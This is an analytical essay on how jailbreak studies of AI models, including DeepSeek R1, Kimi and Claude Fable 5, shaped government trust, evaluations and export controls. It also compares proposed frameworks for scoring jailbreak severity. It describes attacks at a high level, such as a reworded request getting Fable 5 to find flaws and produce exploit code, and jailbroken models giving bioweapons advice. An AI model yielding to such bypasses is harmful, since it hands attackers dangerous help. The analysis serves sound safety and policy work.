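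FAR.AI's funders include the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum supports, so three of the four companies have at least an indirect financial connection to FAR.AI. The results don't consistently favor those three, since Google is one of them and its model did badly. Timm and colleagues thank two firms for helping to check the requests but don't say whether any developer has paid FAR.AI for other work. Gray Swan (2026), a security company that launched its own comparison in December, is more explicit about such work. It does private evaluations for AI companies but says it pays for its public ones itself, controls what they report and has a published policy on conflicts of interest.

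FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard with each major release and to add models with downloadable weights, but its announcements up to late September 2026 mention no second edition. By December, Gray Swan was testing Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. FAR.AI used fixed attacks, which did not test the effect of sustained pressure.

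## Academic jailbreak results in government reports and laws

FAR.AI suggested that governments could apply its standard when they buy AI systems. Officials sometimes cite jailbreak studies, but a citation is weak evidence of what they believe. The study may have changed an official's mind about a company, or the official may already have wanted to restrict that company's products and cited the study as support.

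### A test for a change in trust

A jailbreak result has changed an official's trust in a developer's safety claims if the official cites it and then either asks for evidence that nobody had asked for before or acts differently, and if no other cause explains the change equally well. For example, the official might ask for an independent test instead of the developer's own report. A ministry would go further if it refused to buy a product it would otherwise have bought.

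A citation alone is weak evidence that a study changed an official's mind. Suppose, for illustration, that officials whose minds the study changed would cite it 90% of the time and those who already opposed the company would cite it 60% of the time. A citation would then multiply the odds that the study changed the official's mind by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which would raise a 20% probability to only about 27%.

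The order of events is more informative, since a study can't have caused a policy that officials had already announced. Officials' stated reasons also help, although these aren't always their real ones. A third check is to look for another product that did about as badly in the same study. If officials act against only one of the two, something other than the score probably made the difference.

This test misses officials who read a study, become more suspicious and never mention it, so a result that fails the test may still have had an effect.

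### The test of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with downloadable weights, and the company's app soon became the most downloaded on Apple's App Store. On 31 January, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a jailbreak test of R1 (Fortune, 2025). Some of the team, which included Singer and Karbasi, had worked on Tree of Attacks.

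The assessment used 50 requests drawn at random from the 400 in HarmBench, the public collection that the UK AI Security Institute had also used. An automated jailbreaking program ran on each request, with the models set to give their least random replies. Software detected refusals, and people checked the apparent successes. The assessment cost less than $50, and the attack succeeded on all 50 requests.

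The attack succeeded on all 50 requests to R1, which is a strong result. If it worked on only 94% of such requests, it would succeed on 50 in a row less than 5% of the time. Llama 3.1, an American model from Meta that also has downloadable weights, did about as badly. Futurism reported that the attack succeeded on 96% of requests to it, and the difference of two requests out of 50 could easily be chance. According to Capacity, the rates were 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26% for OpenAI's o1.

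Singer and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the model gave an affirmative answer, and they did not report the query budget or how useful the answers were. HarmBench covers a wide range of harms, from copyright violations to chemical weapons, so an official can't tell from a score of 100% how much R1 would help someone build a weapon. The article also recommends that businesses use third-party safeguards, which Cisco sells.

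The researchers suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have weakened R1's safety. Their test can't show this, because it compared finished models that differed in many ways. Llama's score also counts against blaming a small budget, since Meta is one of the richest companies in the industry.

### Who in government used the result

A security assessment of DeepSeek by the State of Tennessee cites Cisco's 100% figure under core security vulnerabilities and recommends adding all known DeepSeek models to a list of blocked software. The state also objects to DeepSeek's data practices and operational security, and notes that the US Navy and several states had already banned the product. Tennessee could well have made the same recommendation if Cisco had published nothing, so the assessment doesn't meet the third condition of the test.

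Tennessee also seems to have reversed one of the figures. It gives a success rate of 14% for attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but SecurityWeek put every rival except o1 between 36% and 96%. A reader's comment under Cisco's article gives 86% for ChatGPT. If the comment is right, 14% is the share of attacks that GPT-4o blocked, and the gap between GPT-4o and DeepSeek was 14 percentage points instead of 86. In that case, a state that blocked DeepSeek because of its jailbreak score would have had nearly as much reason to block GPT-4o.

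The Washington think tank CSIS cited the same test in *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* as evidence that the model lacked robust safeguards.

Members of Congress moved quickly against DeepSeek, mainly because of concerns about data going to China rather than jailbreak results. Six days after the Cisco test, Confino (2025) reported in *A new bill would ban DeepSeek from government devices* that lawmakers wanted the ban because hidden code in the app could send data to a Chinese telecom company. In March, the Alabama Attorney General (2025) joined a coalition of 21 attorneys general in support of the bill, warning that DeepSeek could send user data directly to the Chinese Communist Party. Senators Bill Cassidy and Jacky Rosen later proposed to stop federal contractors from using the model on government work, also citing data going to China, according to CyberScoop's *Senators move to quash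 the use of Chinese AI system*.

The same concern comes first in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the House Select Committee on China's April announcement of a bipartisan investigation. The announcement also accuses DeepSeek of manipulating information to suit the Communist Party and of training its model on unlawfully obtained material. For the last charge, the committee drew on testimony from OpenAI, which Gizmodo reported as saying that DeepSeek's staff had bypassed OpenAI's guardrails to copy its models' reasoning. The committee concluded that DeepSeek had probably broken the law, but it did not ask why OpenAI's guardrails had failed.

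On 1 August, seven members of the U.S. Senate (2025) wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that R1 produced potentially harmful content at higher rates than comparable American models and had probably not gone through thorough safety testing. They relied on a Wall Street Journal article, rather than the Cisco test. The article's reporter, an outsider, had prompted R1 and obtained harmful replies, but the senators had no sample size or success rate from this evidence.

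The senators asked Lutnick about data reaching Chinese servers or the Chinese military, and about export-controlled chips. They also asked how he would use the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US counterpart of the UK Institute, to investigate harm from products built on Chinese models. The CAISI question comes close to a changed demand, but none of their four questions was about how well any model refuses harmful requests or about American developers' safety claims.

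### A congresswoman relies on a developer's test

Representative Haley Stevens asked more directly about refusals in written questions after a June 2025 House hearing. She asked how Congress could require or encourage safety evaluations of foreign AI systems, citing testimony from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that R1 answered questions about biological weapons with minimal refusal. Stevens added that American models like Claude consistently refused the same requests.

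The figures Anthropic supplied in reply don't fully support her. Clark (2025) reports in *Questions for the Record* that Anthropic tested R1-0528, a later version of R1, on 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons that specialists had rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused four of them. Two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12, or about half. That rate may be reasonable, since some of the questions may have had legitimate uses, but it is not consistent refusal. Clark also wrote that the R1 models were not capable enough to create materially new national security risks.

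Here a legislator asked for independent evaluation, as the test for a change in trust requires, but she asked because she believed one developer's private test of a competitor. Anthropic chose the questions and reported the results in a letter, and readers had no way to check them. If anything, this exchange shows trust in a developer's claims. Stevens also asked only about foreign systems, although Clark said in his answer that the government should be able to test any advanced model, foreign or domestic. He conceded that Anthropic knew less about national security than the government did, and asked Congress to authorise CAISI permanently.

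### CAISI tests DeepSeek for itself

CAISI published its own evaluation on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, most of which measured performance. In the jailbreak test, R1-0528, which NIST describes as DeepSeek's most secure model, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

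| Test | Requests | Attack | DeepSeek model | American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer and colleagues, January 2025 | 50 from HarmBench | Automated search | R1 answered 100% | From 26% (o1) to 96% (Llama 3.1) |
| Anthropic's test, reported by Clark, September 2025 | 24 on biological weapons | None mentioned | R1-0528 did not refuse 83% | Claude 4 models did not refuse 46% and 50% |
| CAISI's test, reported by NIST, September 2025 | Overtly malicious requests | A common jailbreaking technique | R1-0528 answered 94% | 8% |

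DeepSeek did worse than leading American models in all three tests, so that finding is fairly secure. The size of the gap depends on the models compared. CAISI left out Llama 3.1, the American model that had done almost as badly as R1 in January. That was reasonable for a comparison with the newest American models, but it makes the gap look more like a difference between countries than it did in the Cisco test.

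The testers' access also affected the comparison. According to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), CAISI ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models instead of using the company's service. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can download GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, so CAISI must have reached those models through the companies, and any filters there would have helped to block the attacks. Testing the American models without such filters might have shown a smaller gap. But CAISI's comparison is the realistic one for misuse, because an attacker can download DeepSeek's weights too.

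NIST's announcement also omits how often R1-0528 answered the same requests without a jailbreak. Anthropic's figures suggest that the model answered many dangerous questions when asked directly. The jailbreak may therefore have added little, in which case the 94% rate reflects weak safety training more than the strength of the jailbreak.

CAISI's evaluation was a change for the government because officials published their own jailbreak scores. NIST attributes the evaluation to President Trump's AI Action Plan, not to the Cisco test. The plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* dates it to July, before the senators wrote their letter. NIST's announcement mentions no earlier jailbreak study. Academic results may have influenced the people who wrote the plan, but no document discussed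 here links those results to it.

Lutnick drew a conclusion about nationality, saying that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". He did not mention that the American models had answered about one in twelve overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique. An official who doubted developers' safety claims in general might have asked OpenAI and Anthropic about that figure.

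### Rivalry with China as the explanation

Rivalry with China explains much of this political response better than the jailbreak scores do. R1 and Llama had almost identical scores on the same test on the same day, but the senators, the attorneys general and the sponsors of the two bills all directed their demands at DeepSeek or at Chinese models generally. Stevens mentioned Llama in another question, but only as an American system that she said DeepSeek had adapted.

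Worries about data are another good explanation for the bans. DeepSeek acknowledged that it sent user data to China, and the senators cited a security firm's discovery that the company had left a database of chat histories and secret keys open to the public. Governments could have kept the app off official phones for these reasons alone, without considering refusals or disliking China. Worries about data explain less well why the senators also asked about products built on R1, since copies of the model can run on other companies' computers. Fear of hidden weaknesses in Chinese technology probably mattered more there.

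Two later events suggest that rivalry with China only partly explains the US government's attention to jailbreaks. In June 2026 the government issued an order over a reported jailbreak of an American model, Claude Fable 5. In July CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that it might resist jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated, though it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. An agency that only wanted to discredit Chinese AI would have had little reason to publish the finding about jailbreak resistance.

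Rivalry and the evidence may also have reinforced each other. Officials who already distrusted DeepSeek were probably more willing to read about its failures, and the failures may have made them more confident. Separating the two influences would require drafts or internal messages from before and after the Cisco test, or an official who demanded the same evidence from Meta.

DeepSeek is a poor example for judging trust in developers' safety claims. Clark pointed out that the company had published no policy committing it to test its models for dangerous capabilities, so officials had no assurances from it to lose faith in. The tests mainly gave them a reason to think better of the American companies that had given such assurances.

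### Mindgard's findings on the Kimi models

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI made a claim that outsiders could dispute. In July 2026 the security firm Mindgard jailbroke two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, and the BBC reported the findings that September. According to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), bdnews24's account of the BBC report, the models discussed biological weapons and assassinations and made further harmful suggestions without being asked. The account gives no sample, query budget or success rate.

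Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that the jailbroken models would discuss any subject. That would make this a universal jailbreak, but supporting that claim would require counting how many of a set of requests the models answered. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* adds that Mindgard did not establish whether the information would work. The findings are good evidence that the safeguards failed, but weak evidence of how much danger resulted. Mindgard's business is testing AI security, so it also had a commercial reason to publicise the findings.

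Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again about a week later. It published a blog post on 12 September, 47 days after the first email, and says that Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC had asked Moonshot for comment. According to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, a Romanian account of the same report, Garraghan defended the decision to publish by saying that Mindgard had warned Moonshot first and had withheld essential details of the method.

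Moonshot then said that it welcomed outside scrutiny and was conducting an internal review, and it asked Mindgard for more information. It also said that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. This doesn't contradict Mindgard, because a model can refuse nearly every plainly worded dangerous request and still comply when given one well-designed jailbreak. Moonshot didn't publish the rate or the requests it tested, so outsiders can't tell whether its tests included jailbreaks.

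Bdnews24's account mentions no response from any government, so the Kimi findings don't meet the first condition of the test. Officials already had other reasons to worry about Moonshot. The OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026) records that in July the US government accused the company of copying an Anthropic model and using banned chips. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) criticized the debate from Beijing to Washington for focusing on who was winning the AI race, when the more pressing question was what the models could do.

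Officials also had their own test results. Soon after Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, the British and American institutes examined it together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations. Mindgard's work extended this to biology and assassinations, but it probably did not much surprise officials who had read the joint assessment.

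Officials might also pay limited attention to jailbreaks of models like Kimi and R1 for a technical reason. Anyone can download these models, and CAISI warns in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it resists jailbreaks. A determined attacker may therefore not need a jailbreak. Jailbreaks still matter for people who use the developer's own service, and they suggest how much effort the developer put into safety.

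### What US arrangements for outside testing cover

The main US arrangements for outside testing depend on companies' consent. Anthropic signed an agreement in August 2024 that allows CAISI to test its models before and after release. The agreement predates R1, so the DeepSeek tests cannot have prompted it. According to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, CAISI's agreements with the major developers cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The article's criticism is that developers otherwise measure safety privately, against their own standards, and need not publish the results.

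An executive order of 2 June 2026 told US agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The passage quoted in the West Point article also calls for a classified process to measure models' advanced cyber capabilities and determine which models count as "covered". That process measures what a model can do, while a jailbreak study measures how easily someone can get the model to do it. Two equally capable models would therefore get the same designation even if one refused every attack and the other refused none. Because the process is classified, academics won't be able to compare their results with the government's.

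Academic research has had a more visible influence on how governments test. The UK Institute's 2024 tests relied on HarmBench and StrongREJECT, both from published research, and CAISI used a jailbreaking technique that was already common. Officials who borrow these methods can check a developer's claims themselves, whether or not an academic result first made them doubt those claims.

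## The Amazon report on Claude Fable 5 and the US export order

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on the model over a reported jailbreak. Anthropic withdrew it worldwide the same evening. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe the controls as the US government's first explicit limit on the release of a leading AI model.

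The report came from industry researchers at Amazon, which has a financial interest in Claude. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and offers Claude through its cloud service.

### From release to shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep those abilities from the public.

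In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company said that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. The statement doesn't break down the hours by group or describe each group's access.

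A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

Accounts differ on how the Amazon finding reached officials. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the matter on 11 June during a scheduled call with the White House about something else. Officials encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. But in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. If so, officials may already have had doubts about the model. Axios adds that at least five other companies called senior officials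 that evening and the next morning, but gives no details of what they reported.

According to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government called the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not do so. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m., requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving a technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

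Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks were deadlocked by 16 June. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What access Amazon's researchers had

Much of what the public knows about the report comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the firm Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity. Anthropic asked her to review it, according to Fortune (2026). Willison (2026) quotes a passage in which she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her. The Register reported that she said she was the only outside expert to have read the report.

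By her account, the researchers queried Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model about open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems when asked directly but complied with a differently worded request. The researchers then did further work on the output by hand. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

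This work required only queries, but Amazon had more access than an ordinary customer. It was one of the first Glasswing partners, so it could compare Fable 5 with Mythos. The published accounts don't show whether the researchers had any other access, such as to classifier scores or Anthropic's internal rules on what to block. They also omit the number of requests, the query budget and the success rate, so it is unclear whether the technique worked nearly every time or only occasionally.

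Amazon had mixed interests. As an investor in Anthropic, it stood to lose from a shutdown, so it is less likely to have exaggerated the finding to harm the company. As a cloud company, it had reason to worry about attacks on its customers and to stay on good terms with the government. Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

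### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. It says it tested the report's examples on other models, and that models including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same exploit demonstration. In its statement of 12 June, the company said other public models could find the flaws without any bypass.

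Anyone with the code samples could check this claim by sending them to the eight models, without knowing anything about Fable 5's classifiers. But few people have seen the report, so outsiders have to rely on tests by Anthropic, whose product was under attack. Moussouris's reading of the report supports Anthropic's account of what it contained. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, and that the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders need every day. She didn't dispute that the bypass was easy, but she thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

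Even if Anthropic's results are correct, they show only that weaker models could also produce these particular outputs. Suppose a test contains ten easy flaws, and both Fable 5 and a much weaker model find all ten. The test can't show whether the same technique would also get Fable 5 to find a difficult flaw that the weaker model would miss. Code with known or planted flaws may well be too easy to reveal that difference.

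Anthropic says the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe a test on harder material. A better test would use flaws that Mythos 5 can find and other public models can't, and compare Fable 5's results with and without the technique. Amazon could have run this test because it had access to both models. If Fable 5 still failed to find those flaws with the technique, Anthropic's defence would be much stronger, but if it found them, officials would have been right to worry about more than the examples in the report.

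Anthropic's description of the finding also changed. On 12 June it referred to a few "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention exploit code. On 30 June it acknowledged the exploit demonstration but still said the technique had involved only routine defensive work. The change may reflect what the company learned in between, since it initially said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

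### The safety margin

Anthropic also argued that the jailbreak had reached only Fable 5's safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that the model blocks as a precaution. Getting an answer to one of these requests does not necessarily bring an attacker closer to dangerous help.

An outsider can't tell from a model's replies whether an answer was in the safety margin or beyond it, because that requires knowing what the classifier is meant to protect. If the model refuses a request and then complies when someone rewords it, the outsider would naturally conclude that the safeguard had failed, even though the answer may have been within the margin.

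After restoring the model, Anthropic published its intended limits for four categories of use. The classifiers are meant to block all *prohibited uses*, such as making ransomware. They also block *high-risk dual use*, which includes developing exploits and finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. *Low-risk dual use* includes finding flaws that other tools can already find, and Anthropic blocks a large fraction of these requests as part of the safety margin. *Benign use* includes repairing simple or already identified flaws.

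Most of what Moussouris describes fits the last two categories, but the exploit demonstration is harder to place. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits because attackers can build them from public reports of flaws. Moussouris says the researchers turned the models' output into scripts for testing repairs. Such a script may have to trigger the original flaw, so the same code could count as a defensive test or as an exploit. Anthropic could argue that the demonstration is harmless because even Haiku 4.5 can produce it, but that wouldn't show that the classifiers worked as intended.

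The detailed list also appeared only after the dispute. A dated internal policy from before 9 June would be better evidence that Anthropic had always regarded this behaviour as part of the safety margin. Government testers who saw the company's rules before the launch could have checked this, unlike a researcher who could only query the model.

Knowing the margin also helps explain how someone could find an easy bypass so soon after thousands of hours of testing. Testers searching for a universal jailbreak may have noticed similar minor bypasses and thought them unimportant, or they may have missed them. Anthropic doesn't say which. Dismissing them would support Anthropic's claim that the finding was trivial, while missing them would suggest that the testing had neglected narrow jailbreaks.

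### Which model answered

The Amazon tests involved three models with different safeguards, so it matters which one produced each result. Sources told Axios that Amazon had found a way into portions of "Mythos" that posed a threat to national security. That description is understandable because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but an answer from Mythos 5 would show little about Fable 5's safeguards, since Anthropic had deliberately given Mythos 5 fewer.

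Public claims on social media are even harder to assess. To judge the claimed jailbreak that Anthropic disputed to SecurityWeek, a reader would need to know which safeguards were active and whether Fable 5 wrote the reply. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8. Someone who overlooks the notice of this switch may attribute Opus 4.8's answer to Fable 5, and readers can't detect the mistake from a cropped screenshot.

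Mistaking a reply from Opus 4.8 for one from Fable 5 makes Fable 5's safeguards look weaker than they are. Opus 4.8 may properly answer a question that Anthropic blocks on Fable 5, because a less capable model's answers on the same subject can do less damage. A tester can avoid the error by recording which model replied. Without that record, even a genuine transcript of harmful advice doesn't prove that someone jailbroke Fable 5.

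### Whether Anthropic took the finding seriously

Some officials objected to Anthropic's conduct as much as to the jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the order would never have happened if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the administration, said Anthropic had put its consumer model ahead of safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls came after "begging them for hours", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

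A person close to Anthropic gave Cai and Haslett a different account of the day, saying that officials first asked for the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at around noon and had him on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes. Anthropic had offered other senior leaders in the meantime. Amodei then took part in three calls. He argued that a specific bypass did not carry the same risk as a jailbreak that removed the safeguards altogether, but Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were not persuaded. A White House official said they had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof".

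Amodei and the officials may have been arguing about different claims. Anthropic had said only that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, while officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Herrera and Nolan note that many experts say no known technique can provide such safeguards.

Judging whether Anthropic was careless would take its internal messages, because queries to the model can't reveal when Amazon's warning arrived, who examined it or what they had done by the time officials called. It would also help to know what officials told the company. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Declining to withdraw a product within 90 minutes on verbal evidence is not clearly irresponsible. But if Amazon had already given Anthropic the full report, the company knew more about the problem than it implied when it complained about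 the government's evidence.

### The new classifier

Anthropic thought the behaviour harmless but trained a new classifier to block it. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may provide information too vague to help an attacker. Johnson reported for CyberScoop that Anthropic and the Commerce Department both said they had agreed on a release with new safeguards.

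Anthropic doesn't publish the number of cases or explain what counted as one. If the remaining 1% were an independent chance of success on each try, someone who tried 100 times would get through at least once about 63% of the time. If the classifier always blocked some requests and always missed a few others, repeating a request would make little difference. The figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, not variations on it.

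The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no rate for this either. If the company was right about the original finding, the fix mainly widened the safety margin and made the product less useful to programmers. Officials who believed the technique could reach more dangerous abilities would have considered this an acceptable tradeoff.

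According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This would be important evidence, because CAISI belongs to the same department that issued the export order. But Anthropic's post doesn't quote CAISI or describe its tests. "Strong" could also mean resistant to universal jailbreaks, in which case CAISI could have agreed and still thought that the Amazon finding needed a repair.

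*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI later failed to find a universal jailbreak, which independently supports that narrower claim. FAR.AI probably tested the repaired version, so its result can't show how secure Fable 5 was on 12 June.

### How to score the severity of a jailbreak

The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious the finding was. On 18 June, Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026) reported that they were drafting a framework to assess such flaws and guide possible government intervention. In July, Anthropic published its own draft severity scale, developed with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, released version 1.0 of its framework. Anthropic's scale and the Forum's use nearly the same four criteria, and both cover only cyber jailbreaks.

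| Criterion | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra ability the attacker gains | "Capability gain", up to 4; a zero ends the scoring | "Capability gain", 0 to 3; 3 means abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| Range of tasks it works on | "Breadth"; zero if it works on only one vulnerability | "Capability scope"; 3 if it works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation |
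| Effort needed to use it | "Ease of weaponization", judged once the attacker has the technique | "Ease of deployment"; 3 if a novice can carry out an automated task with little effort |
| Effort needed to obtain it | "Discoverability"; zero if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | "Ease of discovery"; 3 if anyone can look it up |
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

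CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. CJS-0 is informational, and the higher levels are low, medium, high and critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the sum of the four scores determines an initial level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if a narrow technique revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if a repair would take a long time.

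When the scores are added, a jailbreak that scores 2 for capability gain and breadth and 1 for each of the other criteria has the same total as one with those scores reversed. Both start at the same level, even though the first gives an attacker more power and the second is easier to use. The Forum's framework gives more weight to power. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the score for capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest.

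On Anthropic's account, weaker models could do the same things, so the Amazon finding's capability gain was zero. That would make it CJS-0, whatever its other three scores. Without that rule, the technique would probably have scored high for discoverability, since Moussouris had described it publicly within three days of the order. An official who thought the technique might unlock abilities beyond those of GPT-5.5 would score its capability gain higher and might reach a much higher level. The two sides could therefore use the scale to identify what to test, but settling their disagreement would still have required a test on harder flaws.

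Both frameworks also measure capability gain against the other tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell just before it became public in December 2021 would have been severe, but the same result today would be CJS-0 because every scanner can detect the flaw.

This makes sense when someone has to decide whether to withdraw one product, since removing it would do little good if attackers could use another. But it also means that a jailbreak of one company's model can get a lower severity score because a competitor has released a capable model with poor safeguards, even if the total danger to the public has grown. The Forum addresses part of this problem by stressing that a score of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless or that a company should ignore it.

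Applying the scales fairly may require more than query access, because the Forum's top score for capability gain depends on a comparison with the unprotected model. Access also affects the Forum's score for ease of discovery, which can be zero if finding the technique takes privileged access, very large spending or specialised computing equipment. A flaw that a government tester finds with special access might therefore start with a lower score than one a customer finds by chance. The lower score is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, as long as nobody publishes the technique.

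Kumari's Business Standard article *Explained* describes the Forum's framework as a way for companies and researchers to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. This purpose does not settle how severe a jailbreak must be before a government should restrict a model. The Forum asked for comments until 21 December and advised people not to rely on version 1.0 in the meantime.

### Commitments on government testing

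When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give designated agencies expanded early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its own technical staff working alongside the testers. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share the repaired safeguards so that officials can test them independently. It further committed to joint research, including computing power for government testing, and to work towards a voluntary industry standard.

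Anthropic's promise to share repaired safeguards is probably its most useful commitment, because it would let officials check a figure like "over 99%" for themselves. They could try variations on the reported technique and measure how many harmless requests the new classifier blocks. The commitments don't mention access to weights, activations or gradients, and Anthropic doesn't explain who decides whether a jailbreak is significant or a model is advanced enough to qualify.

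It is unclear how much of this resulted from the Amazon report. Anthropic had been working with CAISI for nearly two years, and the US government had helped test Fable 5 before its release. The company says the commitments combine existing work with new proposals, but doesn't say which parts are new.

Anthropic also opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. These steps may help researchers who don't have access to senior officials. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that even his well-connected organisation, FAR.AI, finds that companies listen to reports but dispute their severity and set their own repair timetables. Anthropic also disputed the severity of Amazon's finding, but Amazon could take its concerns to the Treasury Secretary, and Anthropic had a new classifier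 ready within three weeks.

### Whether the report changed officials' trust

The Fable 5 episode meets the first two conditions of the test for a change in trust. Officials cited Amazon's finding when they explained the order to reporters. They also acted differently. According to Anthropic's side, they raised no objection to the release, then demanded the model's withdrawal three days later. Cai and Haslett report that top officials had new doubts that the safeguards were as secure as Anthropic had suggested. Their report is a more direct sign of lost trust than anything in the DeepSeek case.

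The third condition is that no other cause explains the change equally well, and the administration's earlier conflict with Anthropic is a serious alternative explanation. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using the company's models and labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March 2026, according to a timeline in the Miami Herald. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had been open about his disdain for the company. Sacks had accused it of using fear to win favourable regulation.

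Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute, according to Fortune (2026). His denial is weak evidence, because he would have had reason to deny a connection whether or not there was one. It matters more that Bessent, whom one of Axios' sources called more reasonable than Hegseth, led the response. Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reports that on 19 June, with the controls still in force, President Trump said he didn't regard Anthropic as a national security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly". The government also lifted the order after 18 days, and it would probably have kept it longer if officials had mainly wanted to punish the company.

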